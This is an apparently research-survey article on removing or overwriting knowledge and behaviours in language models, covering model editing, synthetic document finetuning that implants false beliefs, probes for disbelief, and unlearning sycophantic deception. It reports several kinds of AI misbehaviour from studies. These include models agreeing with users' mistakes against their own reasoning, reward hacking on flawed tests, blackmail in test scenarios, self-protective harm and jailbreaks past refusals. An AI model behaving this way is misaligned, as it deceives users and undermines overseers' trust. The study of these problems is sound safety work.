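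For a new open-weight model, the evidence favours filtering the training data, because filtering has withstood a far larger attack. The evidence for better erasure methods is stronger than it was in 2024, but it comes from tests that used small retraining sets and multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues have released filtered and unfiltered models with the same architecture, which would allow a much fairer test. Researchers could apply the best erasure method to the unfiltered model, then retrain it and a filtered model in the same way. If the treated model relearned the field no faster than the filtered one, there would be good reason to think the knowledge was gone.

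## Checking whether the model believes the replacement fact

Editing replaces hazardous knowledge with a different claim instead of only erasing it. A model that fully believed the replacement might no longer rely on the old fact. But testing whether a model believes the replacement is harder than testing whether it gives the new answer, because a belief also affects how the model answers other questions.

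### What changing a belief would require

Philosophers have long studied belief revision, the problem of how a rational person should absorb a new fact. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that model editing faces the same difficulties. It lists twelve open problems, at least three of which matter for removal.

A new fact is often consistent with many possible worlds. If someone learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else. Similarly, if a developer removes "French" as Darrieux's mother tongue without supplying a replacement, it could be any other language, so there is no single set of answers to test the model against. Supplying "English" specifies her mother tongue but not related facts, such as where she was born.

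A model's background beliefs also affect what it should conclude from a new fact. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with someone checking whether all ravens are black. Seeing a green apple settles the matter if the apple was the last unseen object in the world, but is almost no evidence if billions of objects remain. Two rational observers with different beliefs about how many objects remain can therefore draw different conclusions from the same apple. This makes removing knowledge harder, because a model that still believes Darrieux grew up in a French family has good reason to doubt the edit and can work out the old answer.

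It's also unclear whose beliefs an edit changes. Language models learn from text by many authors, and some researchers think models simulate different speakers depending on the context instead of holding one set of beliefs. Training a model to be truthful pushes it towards a single view, but nobody knows how far. If these researchers are right, an edit might change the model's answer as a helpful assistant but leave the old answer available when it imitates a film historian.

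### Comparison with an ideal reasoner

To measure how far an edit falls short of rational revision, Hase and colleagues compared a language model with a Bayesian model. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and generated sentences about people, places and organisations. Some properties depended on others; for example, where people studied made certain occupations more likely. They trained an 83-million-parameter language model on the sentences and fitted the Bayesian model to the same text to calculate the ideal response to each edit.

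For a basic fact, such as where someone studied, the ideal reasoner counts:

P(answer) = (1 + times the answer has appeared) / (number of possible answers + total appearances)

For a fact that depends on another, it averages over the possibilities:

P(occupation) = sum over schools of P(occupation given the school) × P(school)

An edit counts as a batch of new observations, 1,000 of them in one version. Suppose ten sentences have given Darrieux's mother tongue as French and there are only three possible languages. The probability of "French" is then 11/13, or 85%. After 1,000 observations of "English", the probability of "English" is 1,001/1,013, or 98.8%, and that of "French" is 1.1%. The ten French sentences are still in the count, so by this standard even ideal revision outweighs the old evidence without deleting it.

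Hase and colleagues edited the language model by training small rank-one additions to its MLP weights. The edited model gave the new answer to every edited question, but when an edit should also have changed the answer to a dependent question, its answer matched the ideal reasoner's only 1% of the time. One edit changed where the writer Grace Stone Coates had studied. In this invented world, that made "politician" her most likely occupation instead of "Hollywood producer", but the model didn't make the inference. Unchanged answers like this are clues to deleted facts, because someone who sees the old occupation can use it to guess the old school.

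The 1% result may be due more to the model than to editing. The model could memorise each person's occupation separately, so it may never have learned to infer occupations from schools. Even before editing, it also gave inconsistent probabilities to statements containing "and", "or" and "not". Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better.

### Teaching a claim with synthetic documents

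An ordinary edit gives the model one sentence without a source, evidence or context, which is another of the twelve problems. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) surrounds the claim with all of these. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe the recipe, which Slocum and colleagues later refined:

1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including evidence and consequences. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for instance, the description may need to explain whether a year is still the same length.
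2. Have a language model list kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
3. Have it draft many documents of each kind, then criticise and revise them.
4. Add an equal number of ordinary web pages, and start each synthetic document with a short marker that the model isn't trained to produce.
5. Finetune the model to predict the next token of these texts, as in pretraining.

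Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long. Generating them cost between $16 and $80, depending on which model wrote them. Without the marker and the web pages, the finetuned model kept bringing up the claim in answers to barely related questions.

Many features that would make a document convincing to a person had little effect on the model. Replacing the experts and institutions in the documents with famous ones, invented ones or none at all made no clear difference. Documents that opened with a notice that they were false still implanted all but the least plausible claims. Stating the claim directly and agreeing with the original description mattered much more.

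The variety of the training documents also mattered, but only in some tests. A model trained on paraphrases of the description answered direct questions about as well as one trained on varied documents, but did much worse on questions that required several steps of reasoning. Direct questions are therefore a poor way to measure how well a model has absorbed a claim.

In one variation, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a false claim was true. This prevented belief almost entirely, and the model no longer expressed the claim when they removed the instruction. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role rather than what it asserts outside that role. This fits the worry that an edit might affect only one of the speakers a model can imitate.

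### Testing how deep a belief goes

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as the extent to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, usually one at a time, and sorted them into four levels of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
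| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of the real event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with it |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that contradicts it |

The researchers compared SDF with AlphaEdit and with prompting. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the best one for each claim. Another version of Claude judged whether replies fitted the false claim or the truth, and unclear replies didn't count.

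The next table shows six behavioural tests, using the claim that cakes bake at 450°F as an example. The first three items come from the study, and the others illustrate its instructions. The results cover all 24 claims.

| Test | Version for the cake claim | Prompted models | SDF models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical task | Write code for a smart oven | Usually apply the claim | Usually apply the claim |
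| Direct consequence | Describe temperature safety rules for a commercial bakery | Usually apply it | Usually apply it |
| Fermi estimate | Estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment | Usually apply it | Usually apply it |
| Instruction to doubt | Name the right temperature after a warning that recent training included something false | Belief drops sharply | Belief drops slightly |
| Critique | Find what is false in a text that recommends 450°F | Belief drops sharply | Usually miss the error |
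| Debate | Defend 450°F over four turns against another model | Often give up the claim | Usually keep the claim |

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a claim without producing a coherent belief. SDF did well on most claims but struggled with the egregious ones.

The first three tests measure generality, meaning whether the model uses the claim when nobody asks about it. In one example from Slocum and colleagues, the SDF model estimated bakery costs by considering how hotter ovens would affect the equipment's lifespan. But prompted models, whose weights hadn't changed, also passed these tests. The last three tests measure robustness, meaning whether the model defends the claim rather than just going along with it. SDF models sometimes tried to persuade their opponent by citing details from the synthetic documents.

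Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3 32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and lengthened its reasoning in four ways. None consistently reduced belief either, even at about 1,200 tokens. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning at most 10% of the time. In model families ranging from one billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. GPT-4.1 also adopted them readily. None of these models had much training in questioning its own beliefs, so a future model with that training might respond differently.

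The best predictor of SDF's success was the probability the original model assigned to the false answer. On most measures, this explained close to 60% of the variation between claims. A model may act on a claim that contradicts basic knowledge in one test and reject it in another, as with the inverse cube law mentioned at the start. Wang and colleagues also saw this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which applied the false law in a physics problem but chose the true one when shown descriptions of both and asked which was more likely.

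### Was the comparison fair to AlphaEdit?

AlphaEdit changes the object of a single fact, but the claims in this study were stories with many parts, so Slocum and colleagues split each description into single-sentence claims and had a model rewrite each one as an edit. A short sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment. But the context in a longer sentence gets mixed into the hidden state AlphaEdit uses as its key, so the edit attaches to the surrounding words as well as the subject.

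To give AlphaEdit a better chance, the researchers looked for wording that worked well and generated many more versions of each edit, but the extra versions brought no consistent improvement. SDF still used far more computing power, with about 20 million tokens of synthetic text per claim. Hase and colleagues had already complained that comparisons of editing methods don't control for computing power.

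The study therefore shows that AlphaEdit is a poor way to implant a complicated story, which it wasn't designed to do. The study is weaker evidence about single-fact edits like Darrieux's. But the core of the cake claim is a single fact, and AlphaEdit also had trouble with single facts in the true/false tests described earlier. A fairer comparison would use SDF and AlphaEdit to make the same CounterFact edits, then run the belief-depth tests on both.

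SDF still worked when Slocum and colleagues restricted it to rank-one changes in the weight matrices, although it then needed ten passes through the documents instead of one. A change as simple in form as a ROME edit can evidently produce a belief that generalises, so AlphaEdit probably falls short mainly because of its objective. AlphaEdit computes a change that makes the model give one answer after a particular subject, while SDF trains the model to use the claim in thousands of different contexts.

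### Looking for disbelief in the hidden states

A model could learn to act on a claim while still representing it as false. To check, Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to pairs of statements about each implanted claim. For the cake claim, one statement would give 350°F and the other 450°F. After SDF or prompting, the probe usually labelled the implanted statement true and the original false, except for egregious claims. But prompted models abandon their claims under pressure, so this probe result isn't enough to show belief.

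They then designed a stricter test of whether any single direction in the hidden states separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics and tested each probe on the one left out. Including true implanted claims made it harder for a probe to succeed just by detecting which topics came from synthetic documents.

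These probes identified most of the false claims. They missed every claim about events after the training data ended and three of the five about events before it. By this measure, SDF had made the claims they missed indistinguishable from real knowledge.

The probes may have caught some of the others for reasons unrelated to disbelief, since a model can represent a claim as surprising and still believe it. The researchers found that one probe responded partly to signs of hypothetical scenarios and partly to how normal a statement seemed. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have picked up traces of that style.

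The plausible false claims that the probes classified as true are the least useful cases for removal. A model has no knowledge of events after its training data ends, so a false account of them replaces nothing. The model had some true information about the three earlier events, but probably far less than it has about a well-known fact. For the established scientific facts that SDF had to contradict most directly, the stricter probes could still distinguish the implanted claims from true ones.

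### One model that accepts any claim

SDF requires a new training run for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe whatever claim appears in a special tag in its prompt. Each training example consisted of a claim in the tag followed by a document that assumed the claim was true. They then tested the model with new claims in the tag. They counted a reply as belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in its reasoning.

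On simple questions about unseen claims, the rate for Qwen3 8B rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after 100 training claims and 0.86 after 10,000. The appendix reports a rate of only about 0.54 for 100 claims when it excludes replies that cite the prompt, so the higher figures may include some such replies. The unseen claims also came from the same generator as the training claims. On claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 after 100 training claims to about 0.6 after 4,000.

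The beliefs were weaker than those SDF produces one claim at a time. When a user asked whether the model was sure and then twice told it that reliable sources disagreed, it gave up its claims more often than a model trained on the particular claim. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem. A 27-billion-parameter model went along with about 90% of the claims, but at most 20% of the time without citing the prompt, so in most cases it was following the tag.

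Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for acting on the claim and never naming the tag as its source. Scores rose on other tests too, and matched those of ordinary SDF on some. But the reward was almost the same as the definition of belief used to score the model. They point out that the training could have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag without strengthening its belief in the claim.

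They therefore looked for signs of disbelief in the hidden states, using the Jacobian lens. Like the logit lens, it translates hidden states into words, but it first estimates how each state would affect the final layer. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared while the model answered. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false claim in the tag, and nearly absent in the trained models. This suggests that the trained models believed the claims, but it isn't conclusive, because the readings also fell when false statements appeared in the prompt outside the tag. The training may have made the models less likely to register falsehood in general.

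Ordinary SDF also weakens a model's ability to tell real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things, including real entities, Hogwarts and invented minerals, were real or fictional. Models trained on a single claim lost much of their ability to tell the difference, while the model trained with tags kept most of it.

### Replacing hazardous facts with false ones

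Wang and colleagues tried SDF as a form of unlearning. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on false information about four dangerous topics, including how to make a poison and an illegal drug. Someone who gets past the model's refusals should then receive instructions that don't work.

The finetuned model still refused direct requests. The researchers then used a jailbreak that fills the prompt with 400 examples of a model complying. Under this attack, the original model gave accurate information, while the finetuned model almost always gave the false version. An automated search found jailbreaks that worked only on the finetuned models, which then gave false information every time. Finetuning may therefore have made the refusals somewhat easier to bypass, and a score for resisting harmful requests fell from 0.96 to 0.90. General abilities changed little, and college chemistry scores did not drop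 for the two chemical topics.

Replacing a few facts in this way worked better than O'Brien and colleagues' attempt to corrupt a whole field with rewritten documents. This may be partly because all of Wang and colleagues' synthetic documents on a given topic followed the same false account. It is also easier to make a model repeat one false recipe than to stop it from answering a wide range of biology questions.

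A confident false answer only offers protection if the attacker believes it. Wang and colleagues ask whether someone could cross-check the model's replies or get the true information another way, and whether a model with access to tools could still help them. They also recommend telling a widely used model that it has undergone SDF, without necessarily revealing which claims are false. They think models that come to expect training on false information could lose trust in what people tell them.

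### Does believing the new fact erase the old one?

The tagged model gives the clearest evidence that believing a replacement fact is different from erasing the original. Sutradhar and Roger chose a learning rate at which the model adopted false claims when the tag was present but, without the tag, was no more likely to assert them than before training. The same weights therefore support either the false answer or the original one, depending on the prompt, so to the extent that the model believes the false claim, it does so without having lost the true one.

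Ordinary SDF changes the model's answer whatever the prompt, so it might do more damage to the old fact. The transcripts suggest that the model keeps at least some knowledge of that fact. While reasoning about cakes, Qwen mentioned that 350°F was common advice and then settled on 450°F. It could have learned this from the synthetic documents, if they mentioned 350°F as a mistake. That explanation works less well for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which rated the true law of gravity as more likely to be correct even though the synthetic documents contradicted it. The test described both laws, so Haiku didn't have to recall the true one unaided, but it must have kept some of the physics that supports it.

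Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the true information may remain in the weights. They propose finetuning a model to tell its true beliefs from its implanted ones, then checking whether it still can't. The closest existing evidence is Deeb and Roger's retraining test, which recovered most pretraining facts even after training on wrong answers. The sentences stating those answers were much less varied than SDF's documents, so the result may not apply to SDF.

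A direct test would use SDF to implant false answers to many unguessable questions that the model could originally answer, and then apply the same retraining test. However, retraining on some of the true answers could teach the model to avoid whatever the synthetic documents claimed. With two options, this shortcut would give a perfect score even if the model had no trace of the true answers. With four options, including the implanted one, it would give 33% instead of the usual 25%, so only accuracy well above 33% would show that the old facts had survived.

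## Removing an unwanted behaviour

A behaviour such as flattery has no single answer to overwrite. ROME and MEMIT also need a named subject to edit, and a request for help with a crime may run to several sentences without naming one. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore excludes both methods from its tests on harmful replies.

A behaviour also depends on context. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) gives the example of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. Asked neutrally, the model correctly names Filton as the site of Concorde's assembly. When it is told to keep the user happy and the user guesses wrong, it agrees with the user, even after stating the truth in its reasoning. Deleting the fact wouldn't make the model honest. The developer has to stop it from giving false answers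 under this kind of pressure, but it should still be able to keep a surprise party secret or play a character, which also involve withholding the truth.

The same behaviour can come from different motives. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models to assign crews to trading runs, using examples in which the crew that the rules favoured was also the cheapest. Only a case where the two conflict can show whether a model is following the rules or saving money. Correcting a single choice could leave the motive behind it unchanged. Skills cause a similar problem, because a model uses the same programming knowledge to game a coding test as it does to write good code.

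### Toxic replies

Early work concentrated on toxic language. Developers often reduce it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more probable than the other. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, compared GPT-2 medium before and after this training. They treated the output of an MLP layer as a sum of vectors:

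MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …

Each vector v is part of the weights, and each multiplier m depends on the text the model is processing. Some of the vectors promoted swear words and insults. DPO cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but left these vectors almost unchanged. Tiny changes throughout the model had shifted the hidden states so that the toxic vectors received smaller multipliers. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to produce toxic text without removing it, and they brought the toxic replies back by reactivating the vectors.

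Wang, Zhang and colleagues hoped that editing could do better by changing the toxic weights themselves. Their method, DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring), needs only one harmful request, with a safe and an unsafe reply. It picks the layer where the hidden states for the two replies differ most. It then trains that layer's MLP output matrix, the kind of matrix that ROME edits, to make the safe reply more probable. A penalty discourages changes to the model's answer to an ordinary question.

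On SafeEdit, a benchmark that combines 540 harmful questions with 48 prompts designed to get round refusals, DINM raised the share of safe replies to variations of the edited request from 43.5% to 86.7% for Llama 2 7B Chat and from 47.3% to 96.8% for Mistral 7B. But DINM also adds an instruction to the end of every user message to answer correctly if the request is reasonable. On Mistral, this instruction alone raised the average share of safe replies across all five tests from 46% to 72%, compared with 97% for the full method. About half of the improvement therefore needed no change to the weights, and the proportion was similar for Llama.

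Wang and colleagues describe DINM as an attempt to erase toxic regions of the model, but it reduced the toxicity of the edited weights, as measured with a linear probe, by only 2.72%, which is hard to call erasure. They also acknowledge that edited models tended to produce repetitive text.

Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* that a repetitive reply such as "Car. Car. Car." passes a safety classifier because it contains nothing harmful. When they applied strong DINM edits to several newer models, unsafe replies almost disappeared, but Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Ministral 8B produced almost nothing but repeated text. Of the models they tested, only Qwen2 7B gave safe replies without noticeable repetition. Weaker edits caused less repetition but left more unsafe replies.

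Dong and colleagues then made ten edits in a row, each for a different harmful request, and counted both unsafe and repetitive replies as failures. Failures fell steadily only for Llama 2 7B. On Ministral 8B, later edits interfered with earlier ones and unsafe replies increased. Edits made in English also failed to protect most models in other languages.

Toxicity may be too spread out for this kind of edit. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis of DPO on four models, including Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the most toxic vectors in each original model the multipliers they had after DPO, and changed nothing else. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP layers, though almost half of those shifts pushed towards toxicity. The finding corrects the earlier explanation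 of how DPO works. However, the toxic vectors again barely changed, which supports the conclusion that DPO leaves them in place. The finding also makes it unlikely that a developer could remove toxicity by editing one layer.

### Teaching a model that cheating is acceptable

Synthetic documents can change a model's attitude to a behaviour without targeting any particular layer. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether such a change affects what the model learns later. The paper studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score on a task without doing what it was meant to measure. Models that learn to do this in training can start to behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. One explanation is that models have learned from their pretraining data to associate cheating with being a bad AI in general.

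MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), cited by Jose and Stastny, found that developers can prevent the wider misbehaviour with an inoculation prompt, which describes reward hacking as acceptable during training. The model then learns to cheat without learning that it is the kind of AI that misbehaves. This works only if the developer controls the later training. Documents that gave the model the same message in advance might protect it in training the developer doesn't control.

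The experiment had four stages:

1. Jose and Stastny generated about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws in their tasks. They finetuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones.
2. They gave the model belief-depth tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, and asked it to judge examples of its own reward hacking.
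3. They used reinforcement learning to train the model on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The prompt hinted at ways to pass without solving the problem, and the model earned a reward whenever it passed.
4. They measured misalignment by averaging ten scores. Eight came from conversations in which another model probed for bad behaviour, and two came from scenarios in which the model could harm someone to protect or advance itself.

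The documents seemed to have worked at the second stage. The finetuned model's answers were more favourable to reward hacking than the original's on every type of test. They stayed favourable in debates and under prompts designed to undermine this view, and the model's assessments of its own cheating were more lenient.

After reinforcement learning, models trained on the documents were more misaligned than models trained without them. The four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them between 0.25 and 0.36. The runs with documents also averaged higher on each of the ten components. Models trained with an inoculation prompt and no documents still learned to cheat, but they behaved about as well as models that hadn't learned to cheat.

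Part of the difference existed before reinforcement learning began. Training on the documents had already raised the score on one of the two scenarios from about 0 to 0.9, which adds 0.09 to an average of ten scores. Jose and Stastny therefore also report results without that scenario. On this measure, learning to cheat raised the score from 0.298 to 0.432 for the model trained on documents and from 0.265 to 0.298 for the original model, an increase about four times as large with the documents. The model trained on documents learned to cheat sooner, but by the end models in both groups cheated almost every time, so a difference in how often they cheated can't explain the result.

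To check whether documents could influence later learning at all, Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 other documents claiming that AIs that hack rewards tend to judge actions by their consequences. Reward hacking doesn't normally change how Llama reasons about ethics. But after training on these documents, Llama gave far more consequentialist answers to ethical questions once it had learned to hack rewards. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had this effect alone.

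Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can add an association that later training will follow, but do not easily override one the model already has. They suggest that the documents may even have strengthened the link between reward hacking and misalignment, and that this effect outweighed any protective one.

The two experiments also differ in other ways, though, and the content of the documents may matter. One sample document praises AI systems that report the loopholes they find rather than silently exploiting them. The reinforcement learning rewarded models for passing the tests, whether or not they reported anything, so a model that fully accepted the document could still regard what it was learning to do as wrong. The inoculation prompt makes this less likely, because it describes reward hacking as aligned behaviour in the task at hand. However, the model rated its own cheating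 more favourably after training on the documents, so it seems to have applied their message to at least some of what it did.

Jose and Stastny acknowledge that more specific documents, or a much larger number of documents, might have worked better. They used one model and one set of tasks, and trained small added matrices instead of all the weights. Even so, the experiment is a serious problem for anyone who relies on belief-depth tests. A developer who stopped at the second stage would have concluded that the model's beliefs about reward hacking had changed, and expected further training to make it safer than the original.

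### Unlearning deception under pressure

Tang and Khanna tried to remove a behaviour directly. They wanted the model to answer under pressure as the original model answers without it:

P_new(answer | question, pressure) = P_original(answer | question, no pressure)

They built their training data, which they call a contrastive forget set, from the model's own answers. They asked the model each question twice, once neutrally and once with instructions that encouraged deception, such as an instruction to agree with the user. They kept a question only if the model answered truthfully in the neutral version and contradicted that answer in the other. Most examples involved agreeing with a user's mistake. The rest came from MASK, a benchmark in which a model plays a role that gives it a reason to lie.

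They trained QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on up to 500 examples each and tested them on questions not used in training. A program flagged a question if any of three replies asserted the false claim, and Claude then checked the flags. A flagged reply counted as deceptive only if the same model didn't make the claim when asked neutrally. The table also shows how many of 30 harmless secrets each model kept when asked to.

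| Method | Deceptive, DeepSeek | Deceptive, QwQ | Secrets kept, DeepSeek | Secrets kept, QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 66.6% | 28 | 27 |
| NPO | 25.0% | 2.5% | 25 | 18 |
| Copy the neutral reply | 2.5% | 0.7% | 2 | 2 |
| PACT | 2.5% | 1.0% | 25 | 28 |

NPO makes the deceptive reply less probable but doesn't specify what should replace it. On QwQ, it often left the flattery in place and removed only the false claim. Training the model to copy its neutral reply removed almost all the deception but also taught the model to ignore its instructions. The model revealed secrets and broke harmless formatting rules, and its reasoning often stopped mentioning the user. Tang and Khanna call this context blindness. Standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge didn't detect it because they don't include such instructions.

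PACT, the paper's own method, also trains the model to give its neutral answer, but adds a sentence to the reasoning that acknowledges the pressure and declines to give in. Half of the training steps use harmless instructions that the model should keep following. PACT raised QwQ's accuracy under pressure from 4.9% to 73.1%, almost the same as its 73.4% on neutral questions. As a side effect, the model accepted correct suggestions from the user much less often when it couldn't answer a question alone.

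The removal also did not extend fully to other kinds of deception. Tang and Khanna tested the copying method on 300 other MASK questions, and it only halved the rate at which models lied about facts while playing a role. They expect similar results from PACT because it trains the model towards the same answers.

A small amount of training brought the behaviour back. Tang and Khanna trained the model for ten steps, each on one example of a deceptive reply, then counted flags on other questions.

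| Model | Original | After PACT | After ten examples from the forget set | After ten examples from new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 71.1% | 2.9% | 59.3% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek | 63.1% | 6.8% | 78.6% | 77.7% |

This is weaker evidence that the model had kept what it was supposed to lose than the similar retraining test for facts. A model can't work out one random birthday from another, but it can learn from examples of agreeing with mistaken users to agree with others. Ten examples might therefore teach flattery to a model that had never flattered anyone.

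Tang and Khanna partly address this by training the original models on the same ten examples. Afterwards, the original QwQ gave in on only 44% of the questions it had previously resisted, and the original DeepSeek on 31%. The treated models learned to give in more readily, which suggests they were recovering a habit. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the questions a flattering model resists are probably the ones where it is hardest to make it give in. A better control would be a similar model that had never learned to flatter.

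Other evidence points to suppression. Probes of the hidden states could still detect the pressure after unlearning, and the main change was a shift in late layers that opposed the pressure's effect. A few training steps could cancel such a shift. Ordinary training did less to bring the deception back. After 100 steps on honest answers to related questions, models trained to copy their neutral replies were still deceptive only 2% to 6% of the time. By contrast, training on general web text quickly restored the hazardous knowledge in Doshi and Stickland's experiment.

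Simulating the attack during unlearning made the copying method more durable. Flags then rose to only 4.0% on QwQ and 10.7% on DeepSeek after ten examples from the forget set. The protection failed on QwQ after 25 examples, and the simulation made context blindness worse. Tang and Khanna haven't yet shown that they can make PACT durable without losing its advantage.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

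Unlearning starts with a model that already has the unwanted behaviour. Mid-training could shape behaviour earlier, by continuing pretraining on selected documents before the model learns to act as an assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI, then tested them on questions with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned.

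A model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered this to 31%, and adding synthetic documents about AIs behaving well lowered it to 9%. The documents covered situations like those in the questions, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions with no matching documents. Adding good examples worked better than removing text about AI, which fits Jose and Stastny's view that associations are easier to add than to override.

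The benefit persisted after later training. After both models received the same finetuning and DPO, and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could apply the method to an existing base model.

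In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic trained larger models on documents about the constitution that sets out how it wants Claude to behave, and on stories about AIs acting well. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in a test that gives a model a reason to resort to it. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude on scenarios that resembled the tests. About 10,000 examples of good behaviour lowered the average rate of misconduct from 22% to only 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour lowered it to about 3%, but training on scenarios like those in the tests did little to improve behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Training on conversations in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas achieved the same improvement with far less text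 and carried over better to other tests. They warn that training on scenarios too close to a test can hide a problem, because the test can no longer detect it.

OpenAI had less success in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). The researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 of the documents that Tice and colleagues had written, and a second copy on documents about AIs behaving badly. They then used reinforcement learning to teach both to reason. The two models differed as expected on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents. In more realistic conversations, they behaved about equally well, and often better than a model trained on neither set. When the models acted as agents, all three had about the same average score.

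The similarity between the two copies suggests that the documents mainly made the models more aware of alignment as a topic. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. The experiment is therefore a strict test of whether documents alone can change behaviour, but a poor guide to what they add when later training encourages the same behaviour.

Baines and colleagues examined what happens when some finetuning examples contradict the documents a model was trained on. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about a set of rules for assigning crews, then finetuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the rules and minimising cost led to the same choice. When following the rules and minimising cost later conflicted, the model followed the rules 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the finetuning examples with ones that favoured the cheaper crew reduced this to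 13%. In a model trained on documents about maximising profit, the preference for the cheapest crew similarly fell from 92% to 46%.

Comparing millions of tokens with 164 examples makes the documents look weaker than they are, because only those 164 of the 8,192 finetuning examples showed which motive should take priority. But real training data will contain examples that reward the wrong motive, and developers may not notice them if they make up only 2% of the data. Reinforcement learning weakened the effect of the documents even without conflicting examples. In tests on Gemma 4, mid-training increased rule-following by 34% with ordinary finetuning and by only 8% with reinforcement learning when the model didn't reason first.

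Mid-training on documents also only partly taught models rules that finetuning never demonstrated. GLM-4.5-Air followed two such rules 53% of the time after mid-training on documents about them, compared with 19% without it. Gemma 3 27B followed them 37% of the time with mid-training and 26% without it. Most of these results come from a single training run in an invented setting, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models.

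After the 164 examples had changed its choices, GLM-4.5-Air still answered questions about the rules correctly and still stated a preference for following them over making a profit. Baines and colleagues found these answers almost indistinguishable from those of the model that followed the rules 90% of the time. Similarly, the attitude to reward hacking that Jose and Stastny's model expressed in conversation did not match what it learned in later training. Asking a model about its values would have missed the problem in both cases, so a developer needs to test its choices in situations where the old and new motives conflict, and repeat those tests after every later stage of training.

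## Deciding when an edit can be relied on for safety

A developer who edits a model for safety can rarely show that the old knowledge is completely gone, so the practical decision is how much evidence to demand. Four questions, asked in order, settle most of it:

1. What has to go: a stated answer, the knowledge behind it, or a whole capability or behaviour?
2. Who will have access to the model?
3. What would one recovery cost, and could the developer still do anything about it?
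4. Which tests does the model therefore have to pass?

The order saves work because a developer who only needs the model to state a different answer doesn't have to search the hidden states for the old one. For an unwanted behaviour, what the model chooses when motives conflict matters more than any search for stored facts. If knowledge has to be removed, the possible attacks depend on access to the model. Each row of the table adds to the rows above it.

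| What people can do with the model | Attacks this allows | Tests to add |
|---|---|---|
| Send it messages | Rewording, asking repeatedly, leading context, jailbreaks | Many wordings and many replies per question, with a stated attack budget |
| Finetune it through the company's service | Training on related facts or on ordinary text | Retraining on some removed facts and testing held-out ones |
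| Download the weights | Reading hidden states, unusual token divisions, rounding, reversing the edit, unlimited training | All of these, and a comparison with a model that never learned the material |

Access to a model's weights also affects how serious it is if removed knowledge or behaviour is recovered. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over three million downloads a month. OpenAI cannot recall those copies, and anyone who has one can switch off whatever filters came with it.

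### Three cases

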